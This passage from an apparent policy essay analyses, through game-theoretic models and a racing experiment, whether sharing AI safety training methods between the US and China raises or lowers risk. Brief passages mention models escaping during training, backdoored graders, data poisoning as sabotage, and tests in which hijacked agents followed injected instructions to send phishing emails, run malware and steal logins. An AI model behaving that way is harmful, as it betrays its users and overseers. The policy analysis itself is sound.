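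Another weakness is that the pact protects the laggard only while it could still rejoin the race. If the leader builds a technology that settles the contest for good, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin and must rely on the winner's goodwill. A state that expects to be dominated will not give up the race for a supply of useful research. The arrangement seems better suited to rivals who disagree about markets and influence than to those who fear for their survival.

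### Whether anyone can police the selection

Selective sharing assumes that the sender can control what happens to the knowledge it shares. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that a recipient of missile knowledge can keep it, use it and pass it on after a single transfer. It describes a professor in Norway who passed on knowledge that could help Chinese researchers develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Norway expelled him but could not take the knowledge back. Similarly, a safety method given to a Chinese university for civilian research could reach the army, and the sender might never find out.

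The best response to the risk of misuse is to share only methods that the sender could tolerate even the most dangerous actor having. That rules out deals that depend on a promise about how the recipient will use a method, but it leaves many methods worth sharing. The leading state can also share methods gradually. Although it cannot take back a method it has already shared, it can withhold the next one, which gives it some influence as long as models keep changing and developers keep needing new ways to train them.

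Complicated methods are harder to share in small pieces. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety technology to explain that sharing a complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. If a training method works only when experienced engineers set it up, a cautious description may be useless to the recipient. Sending engineers to help would make the method work, but they would see the recipient's systems and might reveal more about their own country's systems than their government intended.

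Sharing information about failures creates a similar problem. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) observes that a developer that reports a failure makes others safer but bears the burden itself and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. A developer that has found a gap in its refusal training could repair its own models before telling a rival. The rival's models would remain exposed during the delay, but this would do less harm than never telling the rival.

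### Spying and delay

A government could also enter talks to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see this as an advantage, saying the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably read such statements too, which gives them a reason to say less. The two sides are already suspicious of each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft surrounded the September 2026 talks.

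Some of this information gathering is the purpose of the exchange. Sheehan wants each side to form a view of how well the other understands the risks, and a delegation can do that only by asking questions and drawing conclusions from the answers. Joint work is more dangerous than a meeting, where each government decides beforehand what its people may say. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may require privileged access to models and testing systems, which a partner could compromise. A government worried about spying should therefore be more willing to exchange written methods than to give the other side's engineers access to its models.

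The other suspicion is that a laggard might prolong talks in the hope that the leader will slow down or postpone new export controls in the meantime. The German Marshall Fund says that recent engagement between the two countries has produced little but frustration, though it still thinks talks could prepare for more serious coordination later. Sheehan's proposal is fairly well protected against stalling, because each country continues its own safety work and the talks do not affect chip controls. If the talks produce nothing, the United States will mainly have lost its experts' time.

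A bargain like the one Stafford and Trager propose is more exposed to cheating, because the laggard could accept the leader's knowledge and secretly continue its forbidden research. They find that such bargains do not require perfect monitoring by either side. That is plausible while the contest is far from over, since a laggard caught cheating would lose years of further help, but a laggard that believes it is a few months from winning would lose much less.

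## Whether rivals use added safety to take larger risks

A state that receives a safety training method can use it to make its planned system safer, or to build a more dangerous system than it would have dared to build before. The second response is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing, where going slightly faster often makes a driver much more likely to win. The essay suggests that training from human feedback may have had a similar effect in AI, because more reliable models may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but this is a guess that the essay does not try to measure.

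### One developer without a rival

Risk compensation does not require competition. In the essay's model, outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and a single developer then chooses how capable to make its system, C. Life without AI is worth k to the developer, each unit of capability adds 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), twice the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. The developer maximises:

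(k + C) × e^(−C/S)

One more unit of capability raises the value of surviving by a fraction of about 1/(k + C) and lowers the chance of surviving by a fraction of about 1/S. The developer stops where these fractions are equal, at C = S − k, or builds nothing if S is less than k.

Suppose k is 1. With one unit of safety work, the developer builds nothing and certainly survives. With two units, it builds a system and has a 61 percent chance of surviving. With four units, the chance is 47 percent, and more safety work lowers it further, towards 37 percent. The essay compares this to early aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes.

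Flying eventually became very safe because, according to the essay, passengers gain little from a plane flown recklessly. In the model, survival also becomes likely eventually if capability has a limit. If C cannot exceed 3, the chance of survival still falls to 47 percent at four units of safety work, but it recovers to 69 percent at eight units and 90 percent at thirty.

Overconfidence can make the problem worse. A developer with four units of safety work and no limit on capability chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3 if it thinks the work is twice as good as it is. Its chance of survival then drops from 47 to 17 percent. A state could make the same mistake if it trusted a foreign method's test scores too much.

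### The safety-performance tradeoff between rivals

Competition gives developers another reason to use added safety to gain performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model of a race to build a risky technology. Each developer picks a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, unless a disaster happens first.

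When every developer learns a new safety method, a system of any given performance becomes safer, but developers also move to higher performance, and so to higher risk, to beat their rivals. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, this risk compensation can eliminate the method's benefit. The group expects it to be worse where accidents also harm outsiders and where no regulator limits the risk, and both conditions hold between rival states.

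Developers stop offsetting added safety with larger risks when they reach the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer that cares little about safety may already be there. It can't practically trade added safety for performance, so any safety improvement lowers its risk. A fairly careful developer is further from the boundary and has room to take larger risks. Small improvements may therefore reduce risk more for a reckless developer than for a careful one, while large improvements reduce it for both.

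The model assumes that the safety method doesn't move the boundary. Training from human feedback probably would move it, since it made GPT-3 far more useful. In such cases, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation even from developers at the boundary, though probably less than from developers far below it.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how a shared method could increase the risk of disaster. Two states race to build an AI system, and the winner deploys its version. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a disaster −1 to both. Each state can build a cautious version with a 1 percent risk of disaster or a bold version with a 20 percent risk. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one builds the bold version, it has an 80 percent chance.

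If both states are cautious, each can expect:

0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.485

If one of them switches to the bold version, it can expect:

0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.478

Neither state gains by switching, so mutual caution is stable. If both states then get a method that cuts each risk by 60 percent, the risk falls to 0.4 percent for the cautious version and 8 percent for the bold one. Staying cautious is now worth 0.494 and switching is worth 0.671. Both states go bold, and the risk of disaster rises from 1 to 8 percent. Each state's expected payoff falls to 0.38, so both would be better off if the method did not exist. But if only one state returned to caution, it would get just 0.13.

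The outcome is different if losing gives a state a payoff of -0.5. Both states were then bold even before they had the method, because a state that switched from mutual caution raised its payoff from 0.24 to 0.38. They stay bold when they receive the method, and the risk falls from 20 to 8 percent.

I chose numbers that make mutual caution fragile. Even a method that cut the risks by 3 percent would have ended mutual caution, and two bold states would be safer than two cautious ones were at the start only if the method cut the risks by more than 95 percent. If a lone bold state won only 55 percent of the time, both states would stay cautious with the method, and the risk would fall to 0.4 percent. The states might also have been bold from the beginning. When losing carries no penalty, mutual boldness is stable too, because each state is bold if it expects the other to be. States that were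 already bold for this reason gain from the method.

A government that has already invented the method faces a different choice, because the method exists whether or not the government shares it. If the government keeps it secret, it will take larger risks itself, and the rival will respond by taking larger risks without the method, which is more dangerous.

| Who has the method | What the states build | Risk of disaster |
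|---|---|---|
| Neither state | Both cautious | 1% |
| Inventor only | Both bold | 14% |
| Both states | Both bold | 8% |
| Inventor only, and law binds it to caution | Both cautious | 0.7% |
| Both states, and law binds the inventor to caution | Inventor cautious, rival bold | 6.5% |

Keeping a safety method secret is safer than sharing it if the state that invented it can stay cautious, but more dangerous if that state would use the method to race. A government that wants to withhold a method because it might make a rival reckless should first ask whether it can restrain its own developers.

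### Why hostile rivals may compensate less

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. When the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or even reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. Enmity gives states a reason to deploy the riskiest versions. Bitter rivals may already be doing so, which would leave them little room to take larger risks. This is why the method reduces risk in the worked example when the penalty for losing is 0.5.

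A government is least willing to help the rival it fears most, yet that rival may be the one that would turn least of the added safety into new risks. The reluctance has a rational basis. If there is no penalty for losing, sharing the method instead of keeping it secret raises the inventor's expected payoff from 0.32 to 0.38. With a penalty of 0.5, the payoff rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, because a rival's victory is bad for the inventor even when the rival's system works. That gain disappears if sharing also lowers the inventor's chance of winning from 50 percent to below 48 percent. High enmity can therefore make sharing better for safety, but it also means that a smaller boost to the rival's capability is enough to leave the inventor worse off.

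Stafford and his co-authors find that helping a laggard catch up can raise or lower the shared risk. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, leaves risky technology alone until it has caught up, so sharing a method that adds capability could bring a second state into a dangerous race. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, so helping it catch up lowers the shared risk. Bostrom argues that a close race leaves the leader no time for safeguards, but he does not account for this danger from a desperate laggard.

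### How much of the benefit survives

Modeling Cooperation cautions that a net rise in risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the tradeoff model, a net rise requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. The worked example assumes the first by cutting both risks by 60 percent. If the method worked only on the cautious version, both states would stay cautious and the risk would fall to 0.4 percent. Many real methods may be closer to this case. For example, training from human feedback may work less well on models whose plans are too complicated for people to judge.

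It is easier to believe that rivals would offset only part of a safety gain by taking larger risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. An accident at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. The baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast the danger. Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the laboratories choose a new speed.

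| Productivity of safety research | Risk if laboratories keep their old speed | Risk after they adjust | Computing power spent on capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 66% | 61% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 59% | 78% |
| Twice baseline | 32% | 44% | 95% |

The laboratories cancel 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk by racing faster. When the productivity of safety research doubles, they do as much capability research as the model allows. In another version, Gan requires each laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. They again race faster, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. Most of the benefit remains in these cases, but the risk is much lower, about 4 percent, when the laboratories use 25 percent for safety and also keep to a common speed limit.

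*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model and gives a less reassuring result. Two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and the danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither advances past a certain limit. At this limit, the proportional gain in profit from advancing slightly further while the rival stands still equals the rate at which disaster arrives. Making the technology less dangerous raises this limit.

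With some of their illustrative values, the gain in profit at the limit is 0.8 per unit of time, and the hazard after t units is:

0.2 × e^(0.4t)

The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. Halving the hazard at every level of technology postpones the limit to about 5.2 units. The firms stop at the same level of danger but take longer to reach it. If they reach the limit, the formula implies that the total chance of disaster rises from 78 to 83 percent. This happens because the method makes every level of technology safer by the same proportion and the firms have no fixed ceiling on capability. The increase is small, but it means that net risk can also rise outside the tradeoff model.

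### Lower danger and faster safety progress

A safety training method could reduce the danger of developing AI too fast, or it could help safety research keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, separate these effects in a model of two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, and a firm's maximum development speed is 1. Disaster can strike both firms whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold, and there is no risk otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

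Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In the simplest version, the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which level firms advance together along the threshold:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not
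- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 allows either racing or pacing. If a new method halves the hazard to 0.45, pacing is no longer stable. Firms that were pacing, with no risk, would start to race and face a hazard for as long as the race lasted. Firms already racing would become safer.

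If joint research leaves the hazard at 0.9 but raises the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer stable. Firms give up less by waiting for safety when it advances almost as fast as they could without waiting.

On this reasoning, continuing cooperation on safety research would encourage restraint more than a one-off transfer that makes recklessness less deadly. But a real method could do both. For example, a better way to detect deception might make today's AI systems less dangerous and also help researchers study the next ones. The model also takes safety progress as given from outside, so it offers no evidence on whether rivals would do less safety research of their own once they could rely on each other's.

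### What sharing reveals about who is ahead

A safety method can reveal something about the system it was designed for, and talks about the method may reveal more. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the effect of such information in a 2016 model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, teams with different abilities can sacrifice safety to improve their chances in a race, which encourages their competitors to do the same. The level of enmity determines how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors found the race more dangerous when teams knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own.

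Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this model. The earlier version assumed that the team with the highest performance always wins, while theirs leaves room for luck. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system works without a disaster if it wins. Safety costs performance, so performance is k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability:

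e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a lead affects who wins. When m is low, a state that is behind can still win by luck, but when it is very high, even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity η. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

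If two states know that they are level and make the same choice, these equations imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × η), or 1 if that is lower. With maximum enmity and a decisiveness of 4, each chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one state is a full unit ahead in capability and both know it, the leader chooses complete safety. The laggard chooses only 0.32, but it wins just 22 percent of the time, so the total risk is 15 percent. Learning that the race is close therefore leads both states to take more risk, while learning that one state is far ahead lowers the total risk.

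Emery-Xu and colleagues compare these effects over the whole range of possible capabilities and find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. An earlier working paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this finding as a correction to Armstrong and his co-authors, whose result holds only in highly decisive races.

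It is hard to say which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, a small lead may be a good predictor of who will win, and revealing that the race is close could do harm. Openness about capabilities looks better if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries.

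This calculation counts only disasters that the winner causes. The danger is greater if the loser can also cause one, because neither state can then ensure safety on its own. This second assumption is probably more realistic for AI, since models have escaped during training, before anyone had won the race. It is also a reason to help the laggard with safety even if the leader is sure to win.

Information also affects whether rivals can slow down together. In the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress until they deploy a system. A firm can then accelerate secretly and build a lead before its rival reacts, which is more attractive when the delay is longer. When danger is low, pacing is impossible however short the delay, but at intermediate levels of danger, quicker disclosure can make it possible.

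Faster disclosure is not always better. In their other model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both keep racing until a disaster occurs. If trust is intermediate, each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first when news of a rival's decision to stop arrives faster. More transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, although very fast detection makes one possible again. Exchanging safety methods might build trust between researchers, but neither government could tell from the exchange alone whether the other had stopped a secret project.

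Gan also considers laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research increases the danger for all, so they slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. This is nearly the reverse of publishing safety methods and hiding capabilities. The slowdown occurs only if publication is complete and immediate, since a delay or a private project would restore the race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without publishing their own. Partial openness about capabilities between the United States and China might therefore bring much less restraint.

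### What people did in an experimental race

All of these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

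The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

If people compensate for safety, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk is lower. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent and found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. From the second round onward, players in a 10 percent group, which was added later, seemed somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe than players in the two riskier groups, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

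The rules may partly explain the weak response. Against a rival who plays Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the winner's expected earnings are about 99 units, compared with 59 for a player who ties by always choosing Safe. Against such a rival, one Unsafe choice therefore has higher expected earnings than none at every level of danger the experiment used.

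The rival's behaviour mattered more. Across 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants after the first round, a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for a player who was one step ahead. This second result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

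If governments behave similarly, a rival's visible recklessness may matter more to them than the exact danger of the technology. A shared method would then improve safety more if it came with evidence that the other side was using it cautiously. But the experiment is weak evidence of what governments would do. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm both states. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry.

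Neither the experiment nor any of the models tests what a state does after a rival gives it a safety method. The models derive behaviour from assumed payoffs, and no participant in the experiment received a safety improvement during the game. A closer test would introduce a safety improvement halfway through a race in which accidents harm both players. In some pairs both players would receive it, in others only the leader would, and the penalty for losing would vary between pairs. That would at least show whether people become bolder when a risk falls, and whether hostile rivals do so less than others.

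## Whether sharing makes sabotage more or less likely

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it expects the rival to lose control of the system, or because it expects the rival to keep control and use the system to dominate others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* names both as possible motives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, treats them together and expects states to disable any rival project they believe "poses an unacceptable risk". Delaney's version of the argument relies only on the fear of dominance. The motive matters for sharing because a safety training method that makes a rival less likely to lose control also makes that rival more likely to end up with a powerful system that obeys it.

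### Which outcome the saboteur fears more

Consider a state that could either give a safety method to a rival's project or sabotage the project. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control, L the harm if it does, w the chance that a controlled project brings dominance, and M the harm of being dominated. If the project runs, the other state can expect a harm of:

qL + (1 − q)wM

A lower q reduces this harm only if L is larger than wM. In an invented example where L is 100, w is 0.5 and M is 60, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the expected harm from 65 to 37. If sabotage would do the state 40 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, it would attack only a project that lacked the method. A more fearful state might put w at 0.95 and M at 120. The same cut in q would raise that state's expected harm from 107 to 112.6. If sabotage would do it 110 units of harm, sharing the method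 would give it a reason to attack.

Since w is at most 1, the harm can rise only for a state that thinks domination is worse than loss of control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. They doubt that states reason this way, and they model a state as caring above all about its own survival, so being at an enemy's mercy is as bad for it as human extinction. If dominance is also certain, wM equals L, and sharing a method does not change the motive for sabotage.

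A state can reasonably fear domination more than loss of control, because L is an average over everything from a minor escape to extinction, and the incidents of summer 2026 did little harm. Suppose one loss of control in ten would be a catastrophe with a harm of 200, and the other nine would each have a harm of 10. L is then 29, just below the 30 that the calmer state expects from a controlled project. Even this state would have slightly more reason to attack after sharing, although it thinks the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as domination.

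The method may also raise w, because an army uses AI more when it trusts it. If w increases from 0.5 to 0.9 in the calmer state's original example, the expected harm with the method rises from 37 to 58.6, and the state still attacks.

### Projects that fear had held back

These sums assume that the builder goes ahead in any case, but the builder has something to lose as well. If it would gain G = 60 from a controlled project and lose L = 100 otherwise, it launches only if q is below:

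G / (G + L) = 60 / 160 = 0.375

The table combines this with the calmer state's original figures, again with sabotage costing 40.

| Chance of losing control | Value of launching to the builder | Harm the other state expects from a launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 65 | The builder does not launch |
| 30% | 12 | 51 | The builder launches and the other state attacks |
| 10% | 44 | 37 | The builder launches and the other state leaves it alone |

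A modest improvement in safety can therefore be the most likely to provoke an attack, because it makes the project attractive enough to start but leaves it dangerous enough to attack. With these numbers, this happens whenever q is between about 14 and 37.5 percent. A builder that foresees the attack may still hold back, but the threat of sabotage is then what restrains it, and that threat has all the weaknesses that critics of MAIM have found. A large improvement prevents the attack but still leaves the other state worse off than it was without the project, since it now expects a harm of 37 instead of none.

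*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar point without the arithmetic. If states do not coordinate, whether they start an intelligence recursion depends on how likely they think they are to lose control of it. A method that lowers their estimate would then make a recursion more likely, unless they would start one anyway. Officials who would accept a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind may already consider the risk low enough to proceed, in which case sharing would make their project safer without causing it.

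The threshold also depends on what each state expects of the other. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers a Chinese success as bad as a Chinese accident. So it builds, and it would do so at any risk below 20 percent. If a shared safety method made China more willing to build and raised that 20 percent to 35, the United States would accept a risk of up to 35 percent in its own project, even though its own systems were no safer.

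Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model of the decision to build. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the most hostile version of the model losing is worth 0. If the states are level and the technology is fairly predictable, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. It prefers to pause along with its rival if:

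0.5 > 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states can keep to a mutual pause only if C, the cost of a catastrophe, is above about 1.6. They do not discuss new safety methods, but their model implies that if a method cut the risk of catastrophe from racing to 5 percent without slowing the racer down, C would have to be above about 6.8. States that put C at 3 could therefore keep to a pause before they had the method, but each would break it afterwards.

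In the same model, if losing safely were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the cost needed for a pause would fall back to about 2.9, and the two states could pause again. A safety method would therefore weaken restraint less if it came with something that made losing the race less bad, such as a share of the winner's technology.

### Whether either side believes in the method

States act on their estimates of q, and those estimates can differ. In the example above, a builder that trusts a new method might estimate the risk at 10 percent and launch. The state that supplied the method may be unable to tell whether the builder uses it properly. If the supplier still estimates the risk at 50 percent, it expects a harm of 65 and attacks. Without the method, the builder would not have launched, and the supplier would have had nothing to attack.

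Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how damaging a catastrophe would be, though they suggest adding differing beliefs to the model later. They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public have grown more worried since 2023. A method that appeared to solve the problem could reverse that trend whether or not it worked. Rendall and colleagues warn of this kind of complacency and compare it with complacency about nuclear deterrence, which states have come to treat as permanent because it has not failed yet.

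The builder may instead worry that the method is a trap. If the builder suspects one of the backdoors that Bucknall and colleagues warn of, it will not use the rival's grader or training data, and q will not change.

Sharing has a different effect on whether the recipient sabotages the sender's project. The sender already had the method, so sharing it does not make that project safer. But the recipient's engineers now know more about how the sender trains its systems. If they think the method is good, their government may worry less about an accident in the sender's project and more about what the sender could do with a system it controls. If they think the method is weak, their government will worry more about an accident.

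The exchange might also alert a government that had not taken superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. That makes them careless about loss of control, but also makes preventive war less likely. An official who hears from a rival that controlling superintelligence takes special methods may well ask what a state could do with one it controlled.

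### Whether the exchange reassures

Rendall and colleagues argue that sharing solutions to alignment would signal cooperative intentions and a wish to avoid a race. But even a state that plans to dominate its rivals has a selfish reason to prevent their accidents, so sharing reveals little about its intentions. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be cooperative or domineering. If a cooperative rival would share a method 90 percent of the time and a domineering one 70 percent, receiving the method should raise the government's confidence that the rival is cooperative from 50 to only 56 percent. Letting inspectors count chips would be a better signal. If a cooperative rival would agree to that 90 percent of the time and a domineering one only 20 percent, the government's confidence should rise from 50 to 82 percent.

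Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the United States should above all reassure Chinese leaders that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. If those leaders saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or even declare war. Reassurance would give them more room to take precautions. As one signal, Brundage and Werner recommend that the American government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software, which people in every country use.

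In the earlier formula, such reassurance lowers w, the chance that a controlled project brings dominance, while a safety method lowers q. The two work well together. For the fearful state in the first example, the method alone raised the expected harm to 112.6. If reassurance also lowered w from 0.95 to 0.4, the expected harm would be 53.2. But it is hard to reassure people with words alone, because they would expect a government planning to overthrow them to say the same thing.

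A history of contact may help. RAND found that earlier engagement was an important reason the United States managed to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. An exchange may most easily reassure states that already talk to each other.

### Who catches up, and what attacks remain possible

Sharing a method that adds capability as well as safety also changes the gap between the two states. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project: China can keep pace if it can steal the research, but if it can't, it may turn to military force, perhaps a limited cyber or conventional attack that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. By this reasoning, the leading state makes an attack on its own project less likely by helping its rival keep up.

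If sharing narrows the gap between rivals, the leading state may become the one with a motive to attack. According to the essay *ai takeoff and nuclear war*, a state that is behind might see no better option than to start a war before its rival becomes safe from retaliation. But if new technology favoured the attacker, even a state clearly in the lead might strike to stop a rival from developing something dangerous. Narrowing the gap therefore reduces the risk of sabotage only if the state that was behind was the more likely attacker.

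A state that has solved the control problem can also use its AI for sabotage. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which the people in charge of a controllable system break into other projects' software to disable them, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. If they don't try, controllable AI that can improve itself may spread until somebody causes a disaster. A government that shares a solution to the control problem would speed up that spread and give its rival a more reliable weapon for sabotage.

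Some safety methods would make sabotage harder to carry out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists poisoning training data on the internet as one way to sabotage a project, and a method that kept a model's behaviour stable despite poisoned data would protect against this. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Attacks might become rarer, but any that did happen would be far more likely to start a war.

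### Before and after an agreement on thresholds

Sharing safety methods is dangerous mostly because it could lead states to launch projects that only fear was holding back. If two states have agreed not to start a recursion and can verify that neither does, the agreement rather than fear restrains them, and a safety method can lower q without triggering a launch. *Superintelligence Strategy* ends with the hope that the powers will ease their rivalry and later carry out a slow recursion that they supervise together. They would need shared safety methods to do this.

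The agreement still has to survive the method. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival keeps the agreement, a state should keep it too when:

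10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 11 percent, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But the threshold is this low only if racing is disastrous. If a safety method makes racing less deadly, so that a lone racer gets 6 and two racers get 4 each, a state should keep the agreement only if p is above 50 percent. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable as the safety method improves.

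An agreement not to seek dominance would not be enough either. It would also have to limit recursive self-improvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would have much reason to sabotage the other once the fear of domination was gone, and a shared safety method that made the rush look safe would remove another restraint.

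This suggests that states should share ordinary methods early, when doing so can build contacts between the two sides, and hold back methods designed for a recursion until inspectors are at work. If a rival is clearly about to start a recursion, withholding these methods will not prevent it, so a state that fears loss of control more than domination should share them at once.

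## Whether shared methods are adopted and work in other models

Sharing a safety method lowers risk only if the recipient uses it and it works in the recipient's models. In the earlier example of a careful leader and a careless laggard, publishing a method that halved the risk lowered the chance of at least one accident from 43 to 24 percent. Suppose the laggard has only a 50 percent chance of adopting the method, and the method removes a quarter of the risk in its models rather than half. The chance of an accident then falls only to 38 percent, a drop of about 5 points instead of 19.

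When a rival adopts only part of a method, the safety benefits of sharing it may shrink more than the downsides do, because the rival can adopt the part that makes its product more useful and skip the part that makes it refuse requests.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. In September 2025, three years after OpenAI published its method for training on human feedback, CAISI published tests of three models from DeepSeek and four from American companies, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AI agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them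 from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. As mentioned earlier, a common jailbreak worked 94 percent of the time on R1-0528 and 8 percent of the time on the American models.

The announcement has a political tone, quoting the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". An agency that works for him might be tempted to pick tests on which American companies do well, but its later results were more favorable to a Chinese developer.

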